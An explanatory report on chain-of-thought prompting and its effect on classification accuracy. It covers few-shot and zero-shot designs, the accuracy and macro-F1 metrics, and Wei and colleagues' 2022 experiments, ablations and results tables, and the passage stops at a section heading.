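# Chain-of-thought prompting and its effect on classification accuracy

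## What are prompts, exemplars and classification tasks?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. It became popular in 2022, in two versions. In January, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few solved problems, with their reasoning, before the question. In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the solved problems and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both groups tested mostly on arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles. People have since applied the technique to a wide range of other tasks, including sorting texts into categories, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative or whether a tweet is sarcastic. It is much less clear that written reasoning helps with these tasks than with arithmetic.

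### One token at a time

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, print such a distribution for the opening "I am sleepy. I start a pot of". The word "coffee" gets 0.661, "water" 0.119 and "tea" 0.057, and the tail runs down to "happy" at about four in a million. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "water" would turn up about one time in eight. (A setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is: near zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.)

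As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model conditions on its own earlier output as well as the user's text. Chain of thought depends on this. Once the model has written "the reviewer plans to see it again", that sentence is part of the input for every later token, including the label. Such a sentence makes the right label more probable if it is helpful and less probable if it is misleading. The model can correct a misleading sentence later, but the sentence stays in the text. Order matters for the same reason, since reasons written after the label cannot have affected it.

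### Prompts and exemplars

A prompt is the whole text that a user gives the model. For classification, it usually comes from a template with a slot for the item. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:" followed by the tweet. An exemplar is a solved example that the user puts in the prompt before the real question.

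The terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" prompting became standard with GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Few-shot prompting supplies a small number of exemplars (typically between 10 and 100 in that paper), and zero-shot prompting supplies only an instruction. Neither method updates the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The name "zero-shot" is slightly misleading, since a model given no exemplars in its prompt may well have been trained on thousands of film reviews.

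Exemplars mostly show the model the task and the output format, according to Jurafsky and Martin, who note that even exemplars with wrong answers can improve a system. However, Schulhoff and colleagues cite work in which changing only the order of the exemplars moved accuracy on some tasks from below 50% to above 90%. They also warn that including ten exemplars of one label and two of another may bias the model towards the first label. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of reasoning in a few-shot prompt therefore has to keep the exemplars and their order the same.

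### Classification tasks

In a classification task, the answer is a single label from a fixed list. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) use five typical tasks in *TextReasoningBench*. The task in SST-2 is to label a sentence as positive or negative. In AG News it is to sort news items into world, sports, business and science or technology, and in TREC-QC it is to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. The other two tasks are to identify whether a tweet is ironic or sarcastic.

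Multiple-choice exams are a borderline case, because the letters A to E stay the same from question to question but the answers they stand for change. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader definition that lets the set of possible answers depend on the question, so "any integer" counts as a label set. Under the narrower definition, an arithmetic word problem is not a classification task, which matters because much of the evidence for chain of thought comes from word problems.

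There are two ways to get a label from a model. One is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Brown and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3, naming the options "True" and "False" rather than 1 and 0 so that the names would be meaningful. The other way is to let the model write freely and then find the label in its text. This is called answer extraction, and it can be done with a rule that looks for a set phrase or with a further prompt that asks for the label. Chain-of-thought prompting makes extraction necessary because the label may come at the end of a paragraph.

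### The grid of four prompts

A prompt either contains exemplars or does not, and it either elicits reasoning or does not, which gives four combinations. Kojima and colleagues set them out side by side for reasoning problems. Here they are for an invented film review whose correct label is "positive":

| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot** | Is this review positive or negative? "Thin plot, wooden acting, and I am going back on Friday." Sentiment: | Is this review positive or negative? "Thin plot, wooden acting, and I am going back on Friday." Let's think step by step. |
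| **Few-shot** | Review: "Two hours I will never get back." Sentiment: negative. Review: "Thin plot, wooden acting, and I am going back on Friday." Sentiment: | Review: "Two hours I will never get back." Reasoning: The reviewer regrets the time spent, which is a complaint. Sentiment: negative. Review: "Thin plot, wooden acting, and I am going back on Friday." Reasoning: |

(A real few-shot prompt would have several exemplars, and at least one for each label.)

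Direct answering means that the model gives its label without writing any reasoning. Under the two chain-of-thought prompts, it first writes some reasoning, such as "The reviewer names two faults but intends to return, and people return to films they enjoy", and then gives a label.

Wei and colleagues proposed few-shot chain of thought and used few-shot direct answering, which they called standard prompting, as the baseline. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes the difference between the two prompts as replacing pairs of input and output with triples of input, chain of thought and output. An exemplar that includes a chain of thought is called a worked exemplar. Zero-shot chain of thought, proposed by Kojima and colleagues, asks the model to reason without showing it any examples of reasoning.

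The literature often confuses the two. Schulhoff and colleagues credit the step-by-step phrase to Kojima, but shortly afterwards refer to Wei's "Zero-Shot prompt", which does not exist. Labels also vary. This report uses "direct answering" for what Guo and colleagues call "IO" (input-output) and Kojima and colleagues call "Zero-shot".

Comparing two prompts in the same row of the grid isolates the effect of the reasoning. If a study instead compares zero-shot direct answering with few-shot chain of thought, the exemplars in the second prompt might account for the whole difference in accuracy.

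### Notation

Write x for the input text, y for a label and z for the reasoning. Direct answering returns the label with the highest probability given the input:

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | x)

Chain of thought has two steps. The model first produces reasoning, then a label that depends on the input and on that reasoning:

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The sign "~" means "drawn from". In both formulas, x stands for the text plus any surrounding instruction or exemplars, so x differs slightly between a step-by-step prompt and a direct one. The formulas also slightly simplify what researchers do in practice. Guo and colleagues define direct answering by the argmax, as above, but in their experiments they sample at a temperature of 0.9 and average five runs. Sampling will sometimes return a label other than the most probable one. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout.

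Chain of thought can change the probability of a label y even when p(y | x, z) is averaged over every z the model might write, weighting each by its probability. The law of total probability would make this average equal the direct-answer probability p(y | x) if y were the same event in both cases. But in direct answering, y is the label as the very next token, while in chain of thought it is the label that appears after a paragraph of other tokens.

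Invented numbers for the film review illustrate the difference. Suppose that under direct answering the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.55 and "positive" 0.45, because "thin" and "wooden" are such strong cues. Greedy decoding then returns the wrong label every time. Suppose also that when the model reasons first, 70% of its chains mention the planned return visit, after which "positive" has probability 0.95. The other 30% focus on the faults, after which "positive" has probability 0.2. The overall probability of the right label is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. If the 70% and 30% were swapped, it would be 0.425, slightly below the 0.45 from direct answering. The result depends on which z the model tends to write and how strongly the label follows it. Self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the majority answer, amplifies whichever tendency is there. With enough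 samples, it would make the 0.725 model nearly always right about this review and the 0.425 model nearly always wrong.

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought, z, before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The direct-answering prompts in the grid make such a model answer directly only if its reasoning can be switched off.

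### Accuracy and macro-F1

Studies of classifiers use two measures of performance that can give conflicting results. One is accuracy, the number of correct labels divided by the number of items. Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. For example, if 10 of 100 messages are sarcastic and 90 are sincere, a classifier that labels every message "sincere" has an accuracy of 90%, even though it can't detect sarcasm.

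Macro-F1 is based on the precision and recall of each label. Precision (P) is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of items belonging to the label that the classifier finds. The label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so the 10 sarcastic messages count as much as the 90 sincere ones.

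Compare the useless classifier with another that finds 8 of the 10 sarcastic messages, at the price of wrongly flagging 12 sincere ones:

| | Always "sincere" | Finds 8 of 10, flags 12 wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for "sarcastic" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "sincere" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

For the second classifier, precision on "sarcastic" is 8/20 and recall is 8/10, which gives an F1 of 0.53. The first classifier never uses the label, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which counts as 0 under the convention of Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. The first classifier has higher accuracy, but the second has much higher macro-F1. If the two columns were one model's results before and after someone asked it to reason, reasoning would seem to have hurt performance as measured by accuracy but helped it a great deal as measured by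 macro-F1.

Such gaps occur in real results. When Guo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, label tweets as sarcastic or not by answering directly, it reached 77.5% accuracy but only 62.1 macro-F1 (out of 100). *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of prompted models that classify software requirements, reports only macro-F1 in its main text because some of its labels are much more common than others.

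Macro-F1 does not treat all labels strictly equally, though people often say it does. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the precision of one label depends on how common the others are. If the second classifier were given 900 sincere messages instead of 90 and made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag 120 sincere messages wrongly. Its precision on "sarcastic" would fall to 8/128 and its macro-F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.52, while its accuracy would hardly change. Macro-F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different mixes of labels, but this problem does not arise when two prompts are tested on the same dataset.

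Opitz and Burst found that "macro-F1" is used for two different formulas. The first, which they recommend, is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. The second averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages, which would give the second classifier 0.75 instead of 0.73. The difference is small here, but it can reach 0.5 in extreme cases, and the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

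Sprague and colleagues suspect that many readers of the research expect chain of thought to beat direct answering on nearly any problem that involves reasoning. But picking a label may involve very little reasoning, and in the toy numbers for the film review, z can push the answer either way. The question is when inserting z makes y right more often, if the input, labels and model stay the same.

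## How did Wei and colleagues build a chain-of-thought prompt?

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a chain of thought z to every exemplar so that the model would write one before its output y. Each exemplar became a triple of input, chain of thought and output, with the chain of thought written as a few sentences of plain English. A model tends to continue the pattern of the text before it, so it writes a few similar sentences for the new question before giving its output.

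### Tennis balls and apples

The first figure in the paper has one exemplar, about tennis balls, and one test question, about apples. Here are both versions, with the wording shortened:

| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| **Exemplar question** | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| **Exemplar answer** | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
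| **New question** | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| **Model's output** | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, so 23 - 20 = 3. It bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

Under standard prompting, "The answer is" and a number come straight after the question. The model has to produce the number with no written working, and it produces 27, which cannot be reached by adding or subtracting 23, 20 and 6. With the worked exemplar, the model first writes 23 - 20 = 3. That 3 is then part of its input, so the model only has to calculate 3 + 6.

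Wei and colleagues admit that a chain like this looks like a solution. They call it a "chain of thought" because the name suggests reasoning towards an answer, whereas solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

### The eight exemplars

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand for maths word problems, since most of the benchmarks had no training set to take examples from. In the last exemplar, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the problem is to find how much money she has left. The chain of thought is 5 × 3 = 15, then 23 - 15 = 8, followed by "The answer is 8."

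None of the eight examples in the prompt takes more than two steps. GSM8K, one of the benchmarks, consists of school math problems that take between two and eight steps, according to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced it. The model therefore often has to write a longer chain than any in the prompt.

One co-author wrote the original chains, and the team did not try out different versions to find the best. Two other co-authors then wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, to check whether the results depended on one person's style. The writers' only instruction was to write down the step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer. The team used eight questions because the input could hold only 1,024 tokens.

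Wei and colleagues used the same eight exemplars for four of the five maths benchmarks. The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice and needs answers such as "(b)", so its prompt has four exemplars with solutions from AQuA's own training set. The tennis-ball exemplar, which Huang and Chang reprint to explain the technique, is not among the eight in the paper's appendix, so anyone who copies the prompt from the figure is not using the one that produced the paper's scores.

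The method involves no fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights). In a blog post about the work, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou (2022) present this as the main difference from earlier ways of getting models to write out their reasoning. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model produced one chain of thought and one answer for each question.

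### The closing phrase

Every maths exemplar ends with "The answer is" followed by the answer. The model copies this wording, so its answer is easy to extract. Kojima and colleagues, who later reran the method, took whatever came after the phrase. If the phrase was missing, they searched backwards from the end of the output for something in the right format. Neither rule works if the model never reaches an answer. Wei and colleagues report that this often happened with small models, which repeated themselves or strayed from the problem.

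More recent work suggests that the closing phrase accounts for much of what the exemplars contribute in newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the 2022 exemplars to recent open models on GSM8K. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, also included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box (a piece of mathematical formatting). The exemplars seemed to help at first, but the usual scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer and incorrectly scored many boxed answers from the prompt without exemplars. When the script took the answer from the box instead, that prompt's score rose substantially.

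Cheng and colleagues also replaced the exemplars' questions and reasoning with "xxx", leaving only the closing phrase. These exemplars still improved the score under the old scoring script, but when the researchers blanked out the phrase too, the score fell back to what it was without exemplars. Under corrected scoring, eight exemplars drawn from the benchmarks' training sets mostly did no better than none, and sometimes did worse.

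For strong models and maths problems, this is evidence against the exemplars rather than against reasoning, since the model reasoned in every condition. The study does not overturn the 2022 results, since it also found that exemplars improved the reasoning of weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B from 2023. In a classifier test, a worked exemplar can raise the score just by making the label easier to find.

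### No instruction and no zero-shot baseline

Nearly all of the prompts in Wei and colleagues begin directly with the first exemplar and have no instruction. The one exception is the prompt for SayCan, a robot-planning task, which opens with a list of the objects, places and commands available to the robot. None of the prompts includes an instruction to reason, such as "Let's think step by step", the sentence that Kojima and colleagues later introduced. Wei and colleagues gave an instruction of that kind only to the human annotators.

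The baseline was standard prompting, so the whole comparison takes place in the few-shot row of the grid. Kojima and colleagues point out that the original paper has no zero-shot scores, and they supply some, using a GPT-3 model and the same eight exemplars. These are their results on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answering | 17.7% |
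| Eight standard exemplars | 33.8% |
| Eight worked exemplars | 93.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting scores 75.3 points higher than zero-shot prompting here. Exemplars without reasoning account for 16.1 of those points, and adding the chains of thought accounts for the other 59.2.

Most of the gain on arithmetic survives this correction, but most of the gain on classification might not, because exemplars also show the model which labels exist and how to write them. Zero-shot scores on classification tasks can also be very low for reasons unrelated to reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues got 12.7% from zero-shot direct answering when they worded the answer prompt to suit the format, and 54.3% when they used the plain words "The answer is". Random guessing would get about 50%. A chain-of-thought prompt that scored 60% would therefore show a gain of about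 47 points over the first baseline but only about 6 over the second.

The 2022 results support the claim that, for certain tasks and large models, exemplars with written reasoning work better than the same exemplars without it. They don't show how either prompt compares with zero-shot prompting, or what effect adding an instruction has.

### Exemplars that end in a label

The paper has no sentiment or topic classification, but several of its benchmarks have labels as answers. Here is one exemplar from each of four, in condensed wording:

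| Task | Input | Chain of thought | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports Understanding | Is this plausible: "Carson Wentz set the pick and roll"? | Wentz plays American football. The pick and roll belongs to basketball. | So the answer is no. |
| StrategyQA | Would a pear sink in water? | A pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, lower than water's. Less dense things float. | So the answer is no. |
| Coin flip | A coin is heads up. Ka flips it, then Sherrie does. Is it still heads up? | That makes two flips, an even number, which leaves the coin heads up. | So the answer is yes. |
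| CommonsenseQA | What soaks up spare ink from a fountain pen: (a) shirt pocket, (b) calligrapher's hand, (c) inkwell, (d) desk drawer, (e) blotter? | It must be something that absorbs ink, and only a blotter is for that. | So the answer is (e). |

Wei and colleagues balanced the labels well. The sports and coin-flip prompts each have four "yes" and four "no" exemplars, the StrategyQA prompt has three of each, and the seven CommonsenseQA exemplars use every answer letter at least once. They took less care with the order. The coin-flip prompt has two "yes" exemplars, then four "no", then two "yes". Exemplar order made little difference on almost all of their tasks, but it did on coin flips, and they suspect that runs of the same label bias the model.

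For StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, they picked questions at random from the training sets and wrote the chains themselves. Sports Understanding has no training set, so they took exemplars from the start of the test set and scored the model on the rest. (The text of the paper gives the number as ten, but the printed prompt has eight.)

The chains within a task tend to follow a template. In the sports prompt, the first sentence names the athlete's sport and the second names the action's sport, and the label depends on whether the two match. In the CommonsenseQA prompt, the chain states a condition the answer must meet and then names the option that meets it. These exemplars give the model a procedure for choosing the label, whereas with standard exemplars it would have to work one out itself. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this for their symbolic tasks, such as the coin flip, where the model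 only has to repeat the same steps with new names.

This complicates the comparison within the few-shot row. Worked exemplars add both written steps and information about how to decide. If a sarcasm classifier improves when its exemplars explain that praise for something obviously bad is usually sarcastic, the same explanation might have helped just as much if it had been given as an instruction in a prompt that asks for a direct answer. A fair test would put the rule in both prompts.

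Classification labels also make it harder to judge a model's reasoning by its answer. A model rarely gets the right number in a maths problem by accident, but Wei and colleagues warn that with two or five options it is much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

An exemplar for a sentiment task in the same format might look like this. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper:

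| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| **Input** | Is this review positive or negative? "The first hour drags and the songs are forgettable, but I cried at the end and have already sent my sister to see it." |
| **Chain of thought** | The reviewer finds the start slow and the songs weak. But the ending was moving, and people do not send their sisters to films they dislike. |
| **Output** | So the answer is positive. |

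Deleting the middle row turns this into a standard exemplar.

Anyone can check the step in the bagel chain that says 5 × 3 is 15, but the decisive step in the review's chain is the judgement that the recommendation outweighs the complaints, which is more or less the classification itself put into words. Wei and Zhou mention sentiment analysis as a task that models of around 100 billion parameters (weights) already did well with few or no examples. They offered chain of thought for the multi-step problems that such models still got wrong.

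### Where the ingredients came from

Researchers had been using written reasoning for maths problems for at least five years by then. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 algebra problems, some from sources such as the GMAT, an admissions exam, and the rest from crowd workers. Each problem in this dataset, called AQuA, came with answer options and a written rationale. They trained a model to produce the rationale first and the letter of the chosen option last, and the model was twice as accurate as their baseline.

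Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 problems with solutions in everyday language and used them to fine-tune GPT-3. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when they trained it to write a solution before the answer, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone.

Both approaches require people to write thousands of solutions. The few-shot prompting of Brown and colleagues avoids that work, but it performed poorly on problems that require several steps. Wei and colleagues present their method as a way to combine written reasoning with few-shot prompting, by including the reasoning in the prompt's examples without training the model.

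The closest predecessor is the "scratchpad" that Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) described in *Show Your Work*. A scratchpad is intermediate working that the model writes before its answer, such as the carried digits in a long addition. Nye and colleagues mostly fine-tuned models to write scratchpads. But they also tested a model with 137 billion parameters without fine-tuning it, using a prompt that contained four polynomials evaluated term by term. The model evaluated 20.1% of new polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly.

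Nye and colleagues had already used few-shot prompting with worked exemplars. Wei and colleagues mainly added ordinary language. A scratchpad holds carried digits or the values of variables in a program, and it is hard to see what it would hold for a question about pears or basketball. The phrase "step by step" appears in the abstract of Nye and colleagues, so it is older than both 2022 designs.

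### Four claimed advantages

Wei and colleagues list four advantages of the method. The first is that a chain splits a problem into steps, so the model can use more computation on problems that need more steps. Nye and colleagues had argued much the same. A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer immediately, it uses the same amount of computation on a hard question as on an easy one.

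The second attraction is that people can read the chain, see how the model might have reached its answer, and look for where it went wrong, though Wei and colleagues add that nobody can yet fully describe the computation behind an answer. The third is that, in principle, the method applies to any task that people can solve through language. The fourth is that a few worked exemplars are enough to get an existing model to produce a chain of thought, provided that the model is large (about 100 billion parameters in their experiments).

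The first of these implies that the method applies to classification, because people use language to decide whether a review is positive. But the third implies that extra computation will not help with many reviews, because they need no further steps. Wei and colleagues expected the largest gains on hard problems with several steps, and they left tests on more distant tasks, such as translation, to later work.

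## What did the original experiments find, and where did accuracy fall?

The results mostly matched that expectation. Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI. Their scores below compare standard prompting with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Newer models have long since replaced all five, but much of the later work builds on these results.

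### Arithmetic

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with standard prompting and then with chain of thought. ("137B" means 137 billion parameters.)

| Benchmark | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (two to eight steps) | 6.5 → 14.3 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 7.6 → 44.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 42.2 → 94.7 |
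| AddSub (one or two steps) | 43.0 → 51.9 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 90.9 → 89.1 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| SingleOp (one step) | 73.2 → 76.2 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 93.1 → 91.8 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 25.5 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 35.8 | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled the scores of GPT-3, Codex and PaLM. PaLM scored 56.9%, above the previous best of 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 and adding a second model to check its solutions.

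On the easy problems, accuracy mostly fell slightly. A typical SingleOp problem has 7 bottle caps in a box and asks how many there are after Linda puts in 7 more. GPT-3 and Codex did a little worse on these problems when they wrote out their reasoning, and PaLM's score did not change. On AddSub, all three lost about two points. None of these drops means much alone, because GPT-3's loss on SingleOp is about 12 problems out of 562, and the losses on AddSub are seven or eight out of 395. But the models already solved more than 80% of these problems, so they had little room to improve, and writing out the reasoning gave them another chance to make a mistake.

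LaMDA's loss on AQuA is larger. It ended at 20.6%, about what guessing among five options would achieve.

Arithmetic mistakes caused few of the remaining errors. When Wei and colleagues used a Python program to work out the equations in PaLM's chains, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. They also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers. Only 8% of the chains were correct apart from the arithmetic, while 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent in ways that minor edits could not fix. Misunderstanding the text would also matter in classification.

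### Tasks with a label as the answer

Three of the commonsense benchmarks have labels as answers. The results are much less uniform than those on GSM8K:

| Benchmark | UL2 20B | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports Understanding (yes/no) | 57.9 → 65.3 | 59.5 → 85.8 | 69.6 → 82.4 | 71.7 → 98.5 | 80.5 → 95.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 59.0 → 53.3 | 62.4 → 65.4 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 67.1 → 73.2 | 68.6 → 77.8 |
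| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 34.2 → 51.4 | 53.6 → 57.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 82.3 → 77.9 | 78.1 → 79.9 |

Every model improved on sports, and PaLM overtook an unaided sports enthusiast, who scored 84%. PaLM also beat the previous best on StrategyQA, which was 69.4%. (Wei and colleagues give its score as 77.8% in their full table but 75.6% in the text.)

On CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 6.0 points and Codex's by 4.4. These two models had the highest scores on the task with standard prompting, so the drops meant about 29% more errors for GPT-3 and 25% more for Codex.

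The results for sports and CommonsenseQA likely differ because a sports chain splits the decision into two facts and a comparison, while a CommonsenseQA chain leaves the model to make the choice in a single step. A model can also identify the right option in its chain and then give the wrong label. LaMDA did this on a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area. Its chain correctly picked out "people", option (d), but the model then answered (e).

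Wei and colleagues do not explain the losses, but they acknowledge as a limitation that the gains "did not transfer perfectly among models". They say the only exceptions across LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM were GPT-3's results on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, but LaMDA also lost accuracy on AQuA. The chart of commonsense results in the main text includes only PaLM, which improved on all five tasks. The losses of GPT-3 and Codex are in the appendix. Wei and colleagues ran both models with only one order of exemplars, so they did not measure how much the scores vary with the order.

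### Small models

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 13.5% to 3.9% on SingleOp, and the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model fell from 54.1% to 46.8% on StrategyQA. Wei and colleagues describe the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical.

Some of the label scores are too low for bad reasoning to explain. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, fell from 20.6% to 0.9% on StrategyQA, where guessing would score about 50%. Almost none of its outputs can have contained a usable label. Some of the gains are meaningless for the same reason. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model rose from 0.0% to 26.9% on the sports task, which is still far worse than guessing. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model is an exception to the rule about size, since it rose from 55.1%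 to 75.2% on the same task.

### Three ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out whether the method still works without it. Wei and colleagues tried three, each aimed at a different explanation of why the chains help. These are LaMDA 137B's scores. (MAWPS is the collection that includes MultiArith, AddSub and SingleOp.)

| Exemplars contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Coin flip |
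|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not run | not run |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 99.6 |

Prompting the model to write only an equation helped on MAWPS, where the equation is easy to read off the question, but not on GSM8K. This suggests that chains do more than produce an equation for the model to evaluate. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", which uses minutes where it should use points and is also miscalculated. The correct result of that sum is 9, which happens to be the right answer to the problem. With a full chain, LaMDA worked out 4 ×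 1.25 = 5 for the second half and then added the two halves.

The researchers also tested whether any extra tokens help because they give the model more computation before it answers. They had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, and the scores stayed close to those of standard prompting. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough, at least for a model that had not been trained to use them. Computation may still matter, since a row of identical dots cannot hold an intermediate result such as the 3 apples left after lunch.

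The last ablation put the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the chains just remind the model of relevant knowledge. Again the scores stayed close to the baseline. For LaMDA on the sports task, most of the benefit came from writing the steps before choosing the label, rather than from learning a rule in the exemplars. Exemplars with the reasoning at the end still contain the whole rule, but they raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, compared with 26.3 when the reasoning came first. There are no ablations for StrategyQA or CommonsenseQA, where some of the models lost accuracy.

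### Different writers, orders and exemplars

Chains by the two other co-authors also beat standard prompting by a wide margin, but how well they did depended on the task. These scores are again LaMDA 137B's:

| Task | Standard prompting | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Sports | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Coin flip | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

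Writer A's chains, which produced the main results, gave the lowest accuracy of the three writers' chains on GSM8K and the highest on both label tasks. On the coin flip task, A's chains scored 28 points higher than C's, although the questions and correct labels were the same. An experimenter with only C's chains would have reported a gain less than half as large.

On the coin flip task, the effect of exemplar order depended on how the chains were worded. The standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders was 0.3 points for writer A's chains but 11.1 for writer C's. On GSM8K it was at most 1.0 for all three writers. Earlier work that Wei and colleagues cite found that order alone could shift GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 by 39 points, which is larger than most of the effects of reasoning in the tables above.

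The choice of exemplars mattered less, at least for arithmetic. Three random sets from GSM8K's training data, with solutions written by crowd workers, scored between 12.6% and 12.7% on GSM8K, and a deliberately terse version of annotator A's chains scored 11.1%. The gains also generally held when the number of exemplars changed, and standard prompting still scored lower than chain-of-thought prompting when its exemplars were doubled from 8 to 16.

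On some tasks, success depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Two co-authors, despite their best attempts, could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

### When to expect a gain

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give three conditions under which they expect chain of thought to help most:

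1. The task is hard and requires several steps of reasoning.
2. The model is large.
3. The scaling curve is fairly flat, meaning that under standard prompting larger models do little better than smaller ones.

The paper's own results mostly fit these intuitions. On GSM8K, PaLM's standard score rose only from 4.9% to 17.9% as the model grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, and chain of thought then added 39.0 points. On CommonsenseQA, the standard score rose from 19.8% to 78.1%, and chain of thought added 1.8 points. The sports task fits less well, because chain of thought still added 14.9 points after the standard score had risen from 55.1% to 80.5%.

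Labelling the sentiment of a simple review does not meet the first condition and probably not the third, since large models already did it well without reasoning. The conditions would therefore predict a small benefit, but they do not predict a loss such as GPT-3's 6-point drop on CommonsenseQA.

### Right labels from wrong reasoning

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K answers to check the reasoning. According to the appendix, only one reached the right number through faulty reasoning, though the main text says two. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and a third go to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. The model calculated 12 for each group and answered 12 without subtracting, which was correct because 12 penguins remain.

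Such luck is much more common when the answer is a label, and a rough model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a share s of the chains are sound and always lead to the right label, and that the rest amount to random guesses among k labels. Then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) / k

PaLM's accuracy on StrategyQA was 77.8%. The questions have two possible answers, so if every unsound chain led to a random guess, only 55.6% of the chains would be sound, and about 22 percentage points of the accuracy would be luck. When answers are free-form numbers, a random guess is almost never correct, so accuracy is almost the same as the share of sound chains. Real errors are not random guesses, so the true share of lucky answers could be higher or lower, but it would be unsafe to conclude from 77.8% accuracy that 77.8% of the chains were sound.

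### Which parts of a worked exemplar matter?

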